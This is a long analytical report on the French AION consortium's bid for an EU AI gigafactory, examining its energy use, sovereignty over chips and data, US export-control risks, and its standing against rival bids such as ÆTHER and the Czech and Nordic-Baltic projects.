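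The power stations are "sovereign", but France closed its last uranium mine in 2001 and imports all the natural uranium for their fuel. This dependence is milder than with gas, because a few years' supply of uranium takes up little space and several countries sell it. The war in Iran in 2026 gave some evidence of this. It raised fuel prices, but RTE found that French electricity for future delivery was €10.6 per MWh cheaper than a year earlier.

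The founders' best-supported claim is that the power is "low-carbon". Emissions from French power generation averaged 19.6 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At that rate, a campus drawing a gigawatt all year would cause about 172,000 tonnes of emissions. Europe's total emissions could rise by much more, because France could not export the electricity that AION uses. If gas-fired plants abroad replaced all of it at about 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, emissions would rise by 3.5 million tonnes, 20 times as much. That effect should shrink as neighbouring countries add wind and solar power.

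### Land, water and electricity bills

Opponents of the largest French projects object to the loss of land, water use for cooling, noise and competition for electricity, according to Club des 500. At Fouju, Campus IA would cover 90 hectares. Supporters point to jobs and the benefit of keeping data in France. Mayors want to know how much tax revenue they will get and how many jobs will remain once construction ends. Local authorities in the Paris region also fear that data centres, which can raise money faster than factories, will take the power that new industry needs.

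AION's founders have promised to limit the project's environmental impact but have not published figures for water use or explained how they would cool the machines. The objections about land are weaker at Montereau, a former industrial site, than they would be on open fields.

The effect of data centres on household bills can be overstated. RTE's planned spending on grid adaptations and new connections has more than doubled, from €480 million in 2024 to €1.09 billion in 2026. *4,1 milliards d'euros* attributes much of the increase to data centres, but the regulator's breakdown of the original 2026 budget does not support this. That budget allots €404 million to connecting renewable energy and only €157 million to individual connections for new consumers, including data centres. Another €188 million is for shared connections in industrial zones, which data centres may also use.

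CRE expected the companies asking for connections to pay €703 million of this money in 2026, or 62 percent of the original budget for this work. The rest goes into the grid charge that every customer pays, including households. Bills could rise if RTE reinforces the grid for data centres that never open or that use much less power than they reserved, because the cost would then be spread over fewer units of electricity. A campus that ran near full power would pay grid charges on several terawatt-hours a year and could help spread the cost of the network.

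## How independent of American technology would it be?

AION would run on French electricity, but most of its chips would come from American companies that rely on factories in Taiwan. How much this matters depends on the definition of sovereignty. In the tender, EuroHPC JU defines it as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep control of the gigafactory. The European Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* (2026), a resolution that passed by 471 votes to 68, puts more weight on avoiding dependence on foreign actors and single providers.

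A data centre can be independent in some respects and dependent in others. The table shows AION's likely position on seven layers.

| Layer | Question | AION's likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who controls the company? | French founders, with other investors still unknown |
| Law | Whose courts can demand data? | Mainly French, with exceptions for some customers |
| Operation | Who runs the machines? | Scaleway, from within the EU |
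| Software | Whose programs do the machines need? | European cloud platform, American tools for American chips |
| Server assembly | Who builds the racks? | Possibly Bull, with Taiwan's Foxconn |
| Chip design | Who designs the accelerators? | Mostly Nvidia and AMD |
| Chip manufacture | Who makes them? | Mostly TSMC in Taiwan |

### Ownership and operation

All eight founders are French, and the French state owns two of them. AION should therefore be able to meet the tender's rule that the coordinator, the company leading the project, must be under EU control. Besides majority shareholdings, EuroHPC JU counts veto rights, board seats and commercial or financial links as control if they give an outsider decisive influence.

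Even with Iliad's full €4 billion, AION would need about €6 billion more, and some of that could come from American investors. According to Open Future, the Dutch research organisation SOMO found that American investors already finance a significant part of Europe's data centre expansion. Under the tender's rules, they could lend to AION or hold a minority stake, as long as they did not gain control of the coordinator.

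The rules are stricter about who runs the machines. Staff of the coordinator or of the company hosting the site must handle system administration, maintenance and disaster recovery inside the EU, and operating records must stay there too. Scaleway already runs AI clusters in France, so this is probably the easiest part of the sovereignty test for AION to pass.

### What the CLOUD Act can reach

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can demand data from communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction, wherever the servers are. The act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", including European customers' files, but the authorities still need a warrant or another legal order. It grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not apply there, and an appeals court agreed in 2016.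 Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court had ruled on the case.

Whether US investigators can force a company to hand over data depends on who controls the data. An American cloud company has to comply even if its data centre is in Paris. Investigators normally can't compel a French provider with no American business, so they would have to ask the French authorities for help, and French law would apply.

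European ownership gives less protection to a company that also operates in the United States, because American courts may have jurisdiction over it. A prosecutor could serve an order on Capgemini, which has a large American business, but the order would cover only data that Capgemini controls. If Scaleway alone held the customers' data and encryption keys, Capgemini would have little to hand over. AION's legal protection therefore depends on how the founders divide the work as well as on who owns the shares.

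Customers can also encrypt their data and keep the keys. This protects stored data well, but a chip normally has to decrypt data before running a model on it. Some newer chips can protect data while processing it, a technique called confidential computing that EuroHPC JU considers when scoring a bid's security.

The tender requires bidders to protect the site's core data from foreign courts and security services, both in law and in practice, but it exempts anchor customers such as American hyperscalers, which may run their own services on rented capacity. If Microsoft rented part of AION, it would control its customers' data there, and the CLOUD Act would apply even though a French company owned the building and machines.

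### The software on the chips

Nvidia's accelerators work with CUDA, Nvidia's own set of programming tools, which runs only on its chips. CEPS (2025) argued that relying on Nvidia would not be fatal to a gigafactory's sovereignty if users fully controlled the software that distributes work among the machines. They might not have that control if they developed their models with CUDA, because switching to another company's chips could mean rewriting and retesting code.

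The lock-in to Nvidia is only partial. Many developers use free tools such as PyTorch, which also runs on AMD's chips, and never write CUDA code. ZML, one of AION's partners, makes software that runs the same model on different companies' chips. Switching is hardest for programs that engineers have tuned to Nvidia's hardware.

EuroHPC JU expects each gigafactory to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software by the fourth year after opening. A site that opened at the end of 2028 would have until the end of 2032, only a year before the phase-one payments stopped. AION could move faster, because Scaleway already has a cloud platform and Bull supplies AI software with its servers.

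Customers may not care about independence from American technology. Leevi Saari, an expert at the Amsterdam roundtable described in *The AI Gigafactory*, warned that engineers at European start-ups are more likely to value efficiency and ease of use than sovereignty. If he is right, European software will have to match American tools on convenience.

### Could Bull build the servers?

Bull's factory at Angers, in western France, is the only one in Europe dedicated to building supercomputers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. European-made components account for 70 percent of the machines Bull is building, up from 20 to 30 percent five years ago. That figure could refer to the number of parts or to their cost. A 70 percent share of the cost would be surprising for a rack of Nvidia chips, because the chips are usually the most expensive part. If the figure refers to the number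 of parts, most of the rack's price could still go to an American company.

Bull's Angers factory is also small compared with a gigafactory's needs. Bull spent €80 million on an expansion that raised output from six racks a month to 12, and output could reach 24 a month in 2027. Each Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators would need about 1,390 racks. At 24 racks a month, the factory would take almost five years to build them.

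The tender requires far fewer racks because it counts H100-equivalents, and one Vera Rubin rack provides about 523. The table uses the earlier estimates of AION's computing power, which assume the same ratio of chips to megawatts as Scaleway's 2025 proposal.

| Target | Vera Rubin racks | Months at 12 a month | Months at 24 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 minimum, phase one | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Lot 1 minimum, phase two | 144 | 12 | 6 |
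| AION's first 100 MW | 276 | 23 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 physical accelerators | 1,390 | 116 | 58 |
| AION's full gigawatt | 2,755 | 230 | 115 |

At its planned higher output, Bull's Angers factory could equip AION's first phase within the 18 months that the tender allows, but this would use almost two-thirds of the factory's capacity. Bull is also building the French supercomputer Alice Recoque, which takes 94 racks, and Finland's LUMI-AI.

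These times are only a rough guide, because a supercomputer rack and a Vera Rubin rack contain different equipment and may take different amounts of work. Bull (2026) announced on 1 June that it would build AI servers with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, with an expected initial investment of more than €120 million in France. Foxconn will manufacture the systems and run the first tests on them in Czechia, and Bull will complete the assembly and final checks at Angers. That should let Angers finish more racks a month than it could build alone, although every rack would still have to pass through the factory.

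Vera Rubin will be the first Nvidia system they make this way. In Bull's announcement (2026), Scaleway's chief executive, Damien Lucas, called it "a more European alternative", which is a fair description. Assembly in Europe creates jobs and skills and makes repairs easier. But the system is still Nvidia's design, and Bull cannot build it unless Nvidia supplies the chips.

### Reliance on Nvidia

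AION's founders do not plan an exclusive deal with any chip supplier, but Nvidia is likely to get a large share of their orders. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy*, Nvidia supplies most of the GPUs in Europe, including 13,800 for Mistral near Paris and nearly 10,000 for Deutsche Telekom in Munich. Nvidia says that Scaleway already rents out Nvidia B300 chips.

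The 18 MEPs who warned the Commission about relying on a single chip supplier asked how the gigafactories would reduce Europe's strategic dependencies, Techzine reported. *Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories* (2026), an open letter published by the robotics group ADR Association, argued that open software standards would not protect a site that bought most of its critical parts from one foreign supplier. It asked the Commission to consider this when judging bids.

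The tender scores bids on supply chain security, which includes dependence on a single vendor and compliance with export controls, but gives it little weight. It is worth 8 of the 100 points for technical quality, or 1.6 percent of the final score. However, EuroHPC rejects a bid that gets fewer than 4 of those 8 points.

The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give bidders "seamless access to necessary hardware", according to IBTimes UK's *EU Opens Bids for Seven AI Super-Hubs To Break US and China* (2026). The letters follow up on the EU's trade deal with the United States, as the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November targeting over €30 billion* (2026) explains. In the August 2025 joint statement on that deal, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

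BTW Media pointed out that these letters are neither chip orders nor delivery guarantees. Having three possible suppliers would still help AION negotiate prices and cope if one of them ran short. This partly answers the MEPs' concern about a single company. But all three are American, so one decision by the US government could affect them all.

### What SiPearl and VSORA can offer

Two of AION's partners design chips in France. LeMagIT expected customers to be able to choose accelerators from both, but SiPearl's first product, Rhea1, is a central processor (CPU), not an accelerator. Rhea1 could replace an American or other foreign CPU in some servers, but AION would still need accelerators. Rhea1 would not fit into the Vera Rubin racks that Bull will build, because Nvidia supplies the CPUs for those too.

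SiPearl's Rhea1 server processor ran for the first time on 13 May 2026, about five years late (van Gerven, *Europe's first homegrown server CPU powers on after five-year delay*, 2026). SiPearl says the chip will be generally available at the end of 2026 and will first be used in the German supercomputer JUPITER (*Rhea1 brought to life, one giant leap for EU sovereignty*, 2026). The memory it needs is scarce, so SiPearl will make only a limited number for selected customers (Tom's Hardware, *SiPearl's long-awaited Rhea CPU finally gets in the lab*, 2026), and AION should not count on large quantities.

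VSORA's Jotunn8 is an inference accelerator. The company completed the design in October 2025 (Harme, 2025) and announced the start of production a few days later (VSORA, 2025). Scaleway does not expect to install its first VSORA chips until the first half of 2027, so large-scale supply is still some way off. If the chips run models cheaply enough, they could do some of the work AION would otherwise give to Nvidia's, though training would still need other accelerators.

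A chip designed in Europe may still be made elsewhere. TSMC makes Rhea1, which has processor cores designed by the British company Arm and memory from South Korea's Samsung, according to eeNews Europe's *SiPearl finally tapes out Europe's supercomputer chip* (2025). DIGITIMES reported that TSMC also makes Jotunn8. Replacing Nvidia with VSORA would therefore reduce AION's dependence on an American designer but not its dependence on Taiwan. Europe has some bargaining power because TSMC makes its most advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

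France wants the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly increasing demand for Nvidia's products, according to Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology*. The tender encourages but does not require European chips, starting in phase two, and lets bidders judge whether the chips are ready. All 11 accelerators on EuroHPC's performance list are American: eight from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. VSORA's chip is not on the list but can still qualify if the bidder calculates its performance score and provides supporting evidence.

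### The risk of export controls

European ownership would not prevent the United States from blocking chip sales to AION. According to The Standard, the US stopped shipping supercomputers to the CEA, the French nuclear agency, in the 1980s, and the CEA turned to Bull for the machines it used to simulate nuclear tests.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. France was exempt, but 17 other EU members were not. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it applied.

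Chips designed in Europe could still be subject to US export controls. The rules can cover chips that a foreign factory makes with American technology, and TSMC uses American equipment.

A ban on new exports would not normally stop AION from using chips it had already installed. The site could keep serving customers, but it would struggle to replace broken parts and would fall behind competitors with newer chips. It might also be unable to complete phase two, in which a Lot 1 site that started at the minimum has to triple its computing power. Buying chips in stages would protect AION's investors if demand were weak, but would leave AION with more chips still to buy if exports stopped.

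### Is partial control worth having?

Open Future mainly objects that the tender may reproduce the dependence it is supposed to reduce, because the largest customers for data centres are American. It cites a Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65 percent of demand for European data centres by 2028. If those companies rented most of a gigafactory and American funds paid for it, Europe would have a new data centre and some control over it, but European companies might get little of the computing power.

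*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter from the European AI Forum on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, asked in March for the exclusion of consortia dominated by non-European hyperscalers. The final rules prevent such companies from controlling the coordinator but allow them to be important customers. EuroHPC JU left these terms unchanged when it extended the deadline in November.

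Partial control would still protect Europe against some risks. A French operator can refuse a foreign request for data that it alone controls, give European customers priority during a shortage, and keep its existing chips running if new ones stop arriving. A customer of an American cloud company has none of these assurances. Europe would also keep the buildings, grid connections and trained staff, and could install European accelerators later if they became good enough. Waiting until all the technology was European would mean renting from American companies for many more years.

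Open Future acknowledges that the tender includes real safeguards. EuroHPC requires operators to screen all users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. Foreign organisations need approval from the public governance body if their access could threaten the EU's security or strategic interests. These powers matter because the public buyers would have little influence as customers alone, since they would use only about 1 percent of the computing time in AION's first phase.

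The reply is weaker if American companies rent most of the capacity. If a hyperscaler took 60 of AION's first 100 megawatts under a long contract, the French operator could promise its other customers priority on only the remaining 40. Open Future also shares the doubts about building such large sites ahead of European demand, and better sovereignty rules would not resolve those doubts.

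## AION's rivals and the state of the selection

AION has not announced whether it has filed a bid or which of the tender's two lots it will enter. France committed its money to Lot 1, the category for medium-sized gigafactories, so the consortium probably has until 4 February 2027 to bid. Its known competitors in that lot are another French group, a Nordic-Baltic alliance and a Czech company that is already building its data centre.

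### Three new deadlines in five weeks

EuroHPC first asked for all bids by 12 November 2026. It has since changed the date three times.

| Date of change | Lot 1 deadline | Lot 2 deadline | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call opens, 30 July | 12 November | 12 November | – |
| Reported 22 October | 3 December | 3 December | Countries and companies have to work together |
| 5 November | 4 February 2027 | 3 December | National budget procedures |
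| 25 November | 4 February 2027 | 30 December | Bidders need more time to prepare |

Nobody had submitted a bid by 22 October, according to unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). That is weak evidence of low interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and early bids earn no extra points. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, called the first delay "very regrettable". She explained that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to cooperate, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026).

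On 5 November EuroHPC JU gave the two lots separate deadlines, so that all member states would have time to finish their budget procedures and commit money to Lot 1. This helps AION, because EuroHPC cannot select a project without a firm commitment from its host country. EuroHPC also replaced the submission links and discarded every draft and finished bid for both lots, so AION would have to file again if it had already done so.

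The most recent change, made eight days before the Lot 2 deadline, gave bidders for that lot almost four more weeks, as El Derecho reported. Lot 1 kept its February deadline, which some Czech reports, including e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, wrongly apply to the whole programme.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to start that year. This looks optimistic for Lot 1, because a decision by the end of March would leave less than eight weeks to assess bids worth billions. If the assessment takes as long as EuroHPC originally planned, the 12-week extension would delay the Lot 1 awards until spring or early summer.

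### Who else is bidding

The table lists the projects with known backers or sites. Spain has confirmed that it is competing in Lot 2. For the others, the lot is inferred from their country's choice when it joined the joint purchase.

| Bid | Main backers | Sites | Planned power | Lot | Government support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AION | Iliad, Ardian, Orange, EDF and four others | Several in France | 100 MW, then 1 GW | 1 | France plans €100 million for one project |
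| ÆTHER | 2CRSi, Axelera AI, SiPearl, Dassault Systèmes and others | Two near Strasbourg | 42 MW, then over 400 MW | 1 | Local authorities |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda | Oulu, Iru, Valmiera and one in Sweden | Not stated | 1 | All four host countries are in the joint purchase |
| Czech bid | České Radiokomunikace (CRA) | Near Prague | Not stated | 1 | The government has approved it and promised money |
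| Spanish bid | Telefónica, ACS, Banco Santander and Multiverse Computing | Móra la Nova and the Madrid region | 54 MW, then up to 179 MW | 2 | The Spanish and Catalan governments are members |
| Portuguese bid | Banco Português de Fomento | Not stated | Grid connection of up to 260 MVA | 2 | "National strategic interest" status |
| Hochtief | Hochtief, other partners uncertain | Not chosen | Not stated | 2 | Germany wants at least one site |
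| Deutsche Telekom | Deutsche Telekom, partners under discussion | Possibly Bavaria | Not stated | 2 | Germany wants at least one site |
| Blue Swan | State of Bavaria | Near Schweinfurt | Not stated | 2 | Bavaria leads the bid |
| Black Sea AI Gigafactory | No clear industrial leader | Romania | Not stated | None | Romania is outside the joint purchase |

Bids may also come from Italy and Poland. Companies proposed sites in both countries in 2025, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Both governments have since joined the joint purchase, Italy in Lot 2 and Poland in Lot 1. It is unclear who would lead either bid now.

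Nine member states did not join: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Romania and Slovenia. The Dutch government had already decided to build something smaller. Austria's absence is more surprising because in June 2025 its chancellor, Christian Stocker, and the mayor of Vienna, Michael Ludwig, signed a formal application to host a site, according to Infostart's *Gigagyárakat finanszíroz az EU a mesterséges intelligencia támogatására* (2025). Unless these countries join later, a gigafactory on their territory has no host government to match the EU's money, so the Romanian project cannot win.

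Lot 1 has four places and five full participant countries: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland. If each country backed one valid bid, AION would fail only if it came last or missed one of the minimum scores. The contest would be harder if a government funded two projects, but AION's most dangerous rival may still be the one in France.

### ÆTHER and the single French place

ÆTHER presented itself in July 2026, about three weeks before the tender opened. It aims to show that European companies can supply nearly everything a gigafactory needs. The French company 2CRSi would build the servers, the Dutch start-up Axelera AI would provide inference chips, and SiPearl would provide central processors. Lupa.cz's *Evropa chce postavit obří datacentra pro AI na vlastních čipech a serverech* also lists four companies for electricity and engineering, and Dassault Systèmes and Viridien for operations,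 security and cloud services. ServerNews' *Консорциум ÆTHER готов взяться за реиндустриализацию и ИИ-возрождение Европы* (2026) names AION as a competitor.

The ÆTHER consortium was negotiating to buy two industrial sites near Strasbourg, according to Boursorama's *2CRSi membre du consortium ÆTHER qui participe à un appel d'offres*. One already had the necessary buildings and permits and could open in 2027 if ÆTHER completed the purchase by the end of October 2026. The other would open a few months later if ÆTHER bought it by the end of December. Together they would start with 42 megawatts and add about 40 within a year. Further capacity, up to the stated aim of more than 400 megawatts, depends on what the grid operator RTE can offer.

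AION's first phase would be more than twice as large as ÆTHER's, but that may not earn it any extra points. At the ratio of chips to power in Scaleway's 2025 proposal, ÆTHER's 42 megawatts would run about 60,000 H100-equivalents, and the score for scale in phase one stops rising at 50,000. With 82 megawatts, ÆTHER could reach about 118,000, above the 100,000 that earns full marks in phase two. ÆTHER's weakness is Lot 1's separate power requirement of 120 megawatts by phase two. ÆTHER would need another 38 megawatts from RTE or a good reason for building less, while AION would need only 20 megawatts more than its first phase.

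These estimates assume that ÆTHER uses chips as efficient as the ones Scaleway had in mind. Axelera's chips are designed for inference and are not on EuroHPC's performance list, so ÆTHER would have to calculate and document their scores. It would also need other accelerators to train large models.

European hardware would help ÆTHER on "EU added value", which is worth 6 of the 100 points in the final score. But if the hardware made computing time 25 percent more expensive than in the cheapest bid, ÆTHER would lose 5 points on price. An all-European design is therefore an advantage only if it costs little more than an American one.

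AION and ÆTHER cannot both win under the present French commitment, because France has promised its €100 million to a single project.

More money would remove this obstacle. France could double its contribution, or the partner countries it is looking for could pay the matching share for a second site. But EuroHPC would still expect sites in at least seven member states, and it can select at most seven projects. Two French winners would fit that aim only if another winning project covered several countries, as the Nordic-Baltic bid would.

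The two groups could also join forces, with Strasbourg becoming one of AION's several sites, but they would have to do so by 4 February, when membership of the bidding groups becomes fixed. There is no public sign of such talks.

### The other bids in Lot 1

Nokia and four other companies announced AI Gigafactory Northern on 16 November. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that the project would link sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with one in Sweden that the partners have yet to choose. Nokia would supply the network between them. Two AI cloud companies, Nscale from Britain and Verda from Finland, would provide the platforms for training and running models.

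The plan seems to have changed recently. In June, Glenn K. Lockwood described a Nokia-led project next to the LUMI supercomputer at Kajaani, a different Finnish town. The alliance announced its members 11 weeks before the deadline and still lacks one of its sites, so it is less prepared than the Czech bid. The rules also require at least 75,000 H100-equivalents at one site by phase two, so the alliance cannot divide a minimum-sized project evenly among four countries. Its advantage is that four governments could share the public contribution.

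CRA's project is further along than AION's in most practical respects. The company is already building a data centre called Gateway near Zbraslav, on the edge of Prague, which it would expand into a gigafactory if it won. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish AI software company, has contracted for 30 megawatts there, a quarter of the power that Lot 1 requires after phase two, and promised to invest 1.2 billion Czech crowns (about €50 million). According to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, Multiverse and the German company Polarise together want tens of megawatts.

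The Czech bid relies less on European hardware. CRA currently buys Nvidia chips, while Lupa.cz expected ÆTHER's reliance on European suppliers to appeal to Brussels. CRA prepared early, so it has reason to dislike the delays. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, complained that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional.

### Partners with more than one project

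Five companies in AION's network are also involved in at least one other bid. All five are linked to a direct competitor in Lot 1.

| Company | Role in AION | Role elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bull | Founder | Supplies servers and software to the Czech bid |
| Equans | Partner | Member of ÆTHER |
| Multiverse Computing | Partner | Member of the Spanish bid, customer and investor in the Czech one |
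| Nokia | Partner | Member of AI Gigafactory Northern |
| SiPearl | Partner | Supplies processors to ÆTHER |

Multiverse is also one of six members of the Spanish consortium in Lot 2, and in Czechia it has agreed to take a specific amount of capacity. In AION, it is one of 19 partners and has no published commitment to invest or buy anything. Nokia, one of five companies behind the Nordic-Baltic bid, is also an AION partner with no published commitment to do either.

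Bull is a founder of AION but only a supplier to the Czech project, and it could gain from both because France and Czechia can each fund a winner. Nokia is also involved in two projects that could both succeed, AION and the Nordic-Baltic one. Equans and SiPearl are each backing two French groups, which is more like a hedge because France has money for only one.

These alliances are therefore more like overlapping networks of suppliers and customers than rival teams. The overlap matters most when the shared partner is a customer. Multiverse may need 30 megawatts in Prague and more in France, but a lender should not assume that the same customer will use capacity at every gigafactory that lists it as a partner.

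### Spain and Portugal prepare for Lot 2

The Spanish consortium has made the most visible progress of the larger projects. On 17 November the Catalan government approved the sale of more than 132,000 square metres of industrial land at Móra la Nova to the public-private company leading the bid. Segre's *Aprobada la venta del suelo para la gigafactoría de IA* put the investment at more than €3 billion and said the first buildings would need only part of the land. A second site would be in the Madrid region, according to Europa Press' *El Incasòl venderá los terrenos para la gigafactoría de IA*.

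Residents and environmental groups have objected. More than a thousand people marched between Móra d'Ebre and Móra la Nova two days before the land sale to demand a pause on several energy and industrial projects in rural areas, as RTVE's *El Govern mou fitxa per impulsar la gigafactoria d'IA* (2026) reported. About 250 organisations supported the march. The environmental group Ecologistes en Acció accused the government of speeding up the procedures before clarifying the project's impact. The government replied that the site would use renewable energy and recycled water.

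Óscar López, Spain's digital minister, said in October that Spain "is going to host" one of the first gigafactories. Spain had not yet filed its bid, and a general election was due on 29 November. But Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that tougher demands on chips would complicate Spain's contest with Germany, Greece and Italy and push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products. Such demands would be harder to meet for a bid like ÆTHER, which is built around European chips, than for AION, which has already promised customers the best GPUs available.

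Portugal may bid separately or together with Spain. On 26 November its government gave the national project a status that guarantees a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, which is close to 260 megawatts for a data centre. But the two governments had been negotiating an "Iberian" bid, which Lockwood's notes from June describe as a joint project at Móra la Nova. A joint bid would reduce the number of competitors for the three places in Lot 2.

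### The companies that hesitated

Large companies in Germany are interested in a gigafactory but have not agreed on a joint bid. Andreas Weiss of the internet industry association Eco warned in June 2025 that competing German bids would make no sense. By October 2026 a joint proposal looked unlikely, and Deutsche Telekom and the retail group Schwarz were each considering their own, according to newmoney's Greek summary of a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

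Of AION's rivals, **Ionos** has changed its plans the most. In June 2025 Uwe Geier of Ionos promised a convincing proposal with strong partners, and that summer it submitted an expression of interest with the construction group Hochtief. In early December 2026 Handelsblatt reported, citing three insiders, that Ionos and Vodafone had left Hochtief's planned consortium. Presse Augsburg, which relayed the story, added that all three companies declined to comment. Hochtief may look for other partners, but it has only until 30 December.

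**Schwarz**, whose interest had cooled during the long tender process, was still weighing a bid in October, so it has hesitated without clearly withdrawing.

**Deutsche Telekom** wants more computing power but dislikes the terms of the tender. Peter Lorenz, who leads the project there, said, "We need the Gigafactory," because the company's Munich data centre was almost full. On 9 November the company announced that it would expand the site to 20 megawatts for almost €250 million. Dauer (2026) reported in *Deutsche Telekom erweitert KI-Factory in München* that customers had booked all of the site's first stage within seven months.

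Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that Tim Höttges, the chief executive, still set conditions for a gigafactory because he thought the tender promised too little use of the site. A full 20-megawatt data centre is good evidence of demand, but Lot 2 requires 150 megawatts after phase two, more than seven times as much, so the two positions are compatible. The company is also in talks with partners about a larger investment in Bavaria and has made no final decision. It is not clear whether those talks concern Blue Swan, the Bavarian state's project at a former barracks near Schweinfurt.

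**Telefónica** has stayed in the Spanish consortium, and El Derecho still listed it as a member after the late-November extension. According to Lockwood's notes, its planned share is 10 to 15 percent of a €4 billion budget, or €400–600 million. Its partners, other investors and lenders would have to provide the rest.

In June 2025, a spokesman for the software company SAP said it would not take part in the German project and preferred to supply software. He added that SAP had no particular need to use the site itself.

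These companies were reluctant to build at the size and speed the tender requires in return for the public orders it offers. Not all of them doubted that Europe needs more computing power, and Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz are building it. AION's founders face the same trade-off in Lot 1, where both the minimum size and the public orders are smaller.

### How AION measures up

AION's financial backing is probably its greatest strength. Iliad has offered up to €4 billion, about as much as the Spanish project is expected to cost. EDF and Orange have large revenues, and Ardian knows how to finance infrastructure. Financial feasibility counts for a fifth of the final score, and the assessors will look for firm commitments from investors. Iliad's offer depends on AION winning, which is normal in a tender, but the founders would have to turn it into a signed financing plan and add commitments of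 their own.

AION is also well placed to provide services. Half of the public computing time in Lot 1 is for finished AI services for public administrations and small companies. Scaleway already runs a cloud platform, while Capgemini and Artefact help organisations use AI. Nscale and Verda give the Nordic-Baltic bid comparable experience in renting out chips, but that bid's announced members include no consulting firm of Capgemini's size.

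Price carries the most weight, a quarter of the final score, and no bidder has published its price. AION's size could help it on price, though not on the scale score. At €3 an hour, the public orders in phase one would take about 1 percent of the capacity of AION's first 100 megawatts. If AION halved the price, it would owe the public buyers twice as many hours, or about 2 percent of that capacity. For a 42-megawatt site with equally efficient chips, the same price cut would raise the public buyers' share from 2.5 to 5 percent.

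If AION offered a very low price, it would also sell up to €800 million of later computing time at a discount, because EuroHPC will calculate the phase-two price from the original one.

Readiness is AION's clearest weakness, given the 18-month limit for opening the first phase. CRA is already building, and ÆTHER described its first Strasbourg site as equipped and permitted. AION has not named the site for its first 100 megawatts, and the most likely one, Montereau, may not have power until the end of 2028. The tender's delays help a little by giving RTE more time to finish the connection before AION would have to open.

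AION also has less evidence of private demand, which the tender calls for, than the Czech bid. The Czech bidders can cite Multiverse's 30 megawatts, while AION has so far reported only expressions of interest. A contract with Mistral would give AION a firm customer.

AION falls between its two most advanced rivals on technological sovereignty. It has French ownership and two French chip designers among its partners, but ÆTHER plans to rely more on European hardware. The Czech project has similar European partners, including Bull, and would also use Nvidia chips. EU added value is worth only 6 points, so these differences are unlikely to decide the contest unless the bids are close.

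AION therefore looks like a strong candidate for one of the four places in Lot 1, as long as it finishes ahead of ÆTHER. The February deadline gives the founders 12 more weeks than the original schedule to choose a first site, sign up customers and agree on who would own the company that builds the gigafactory.
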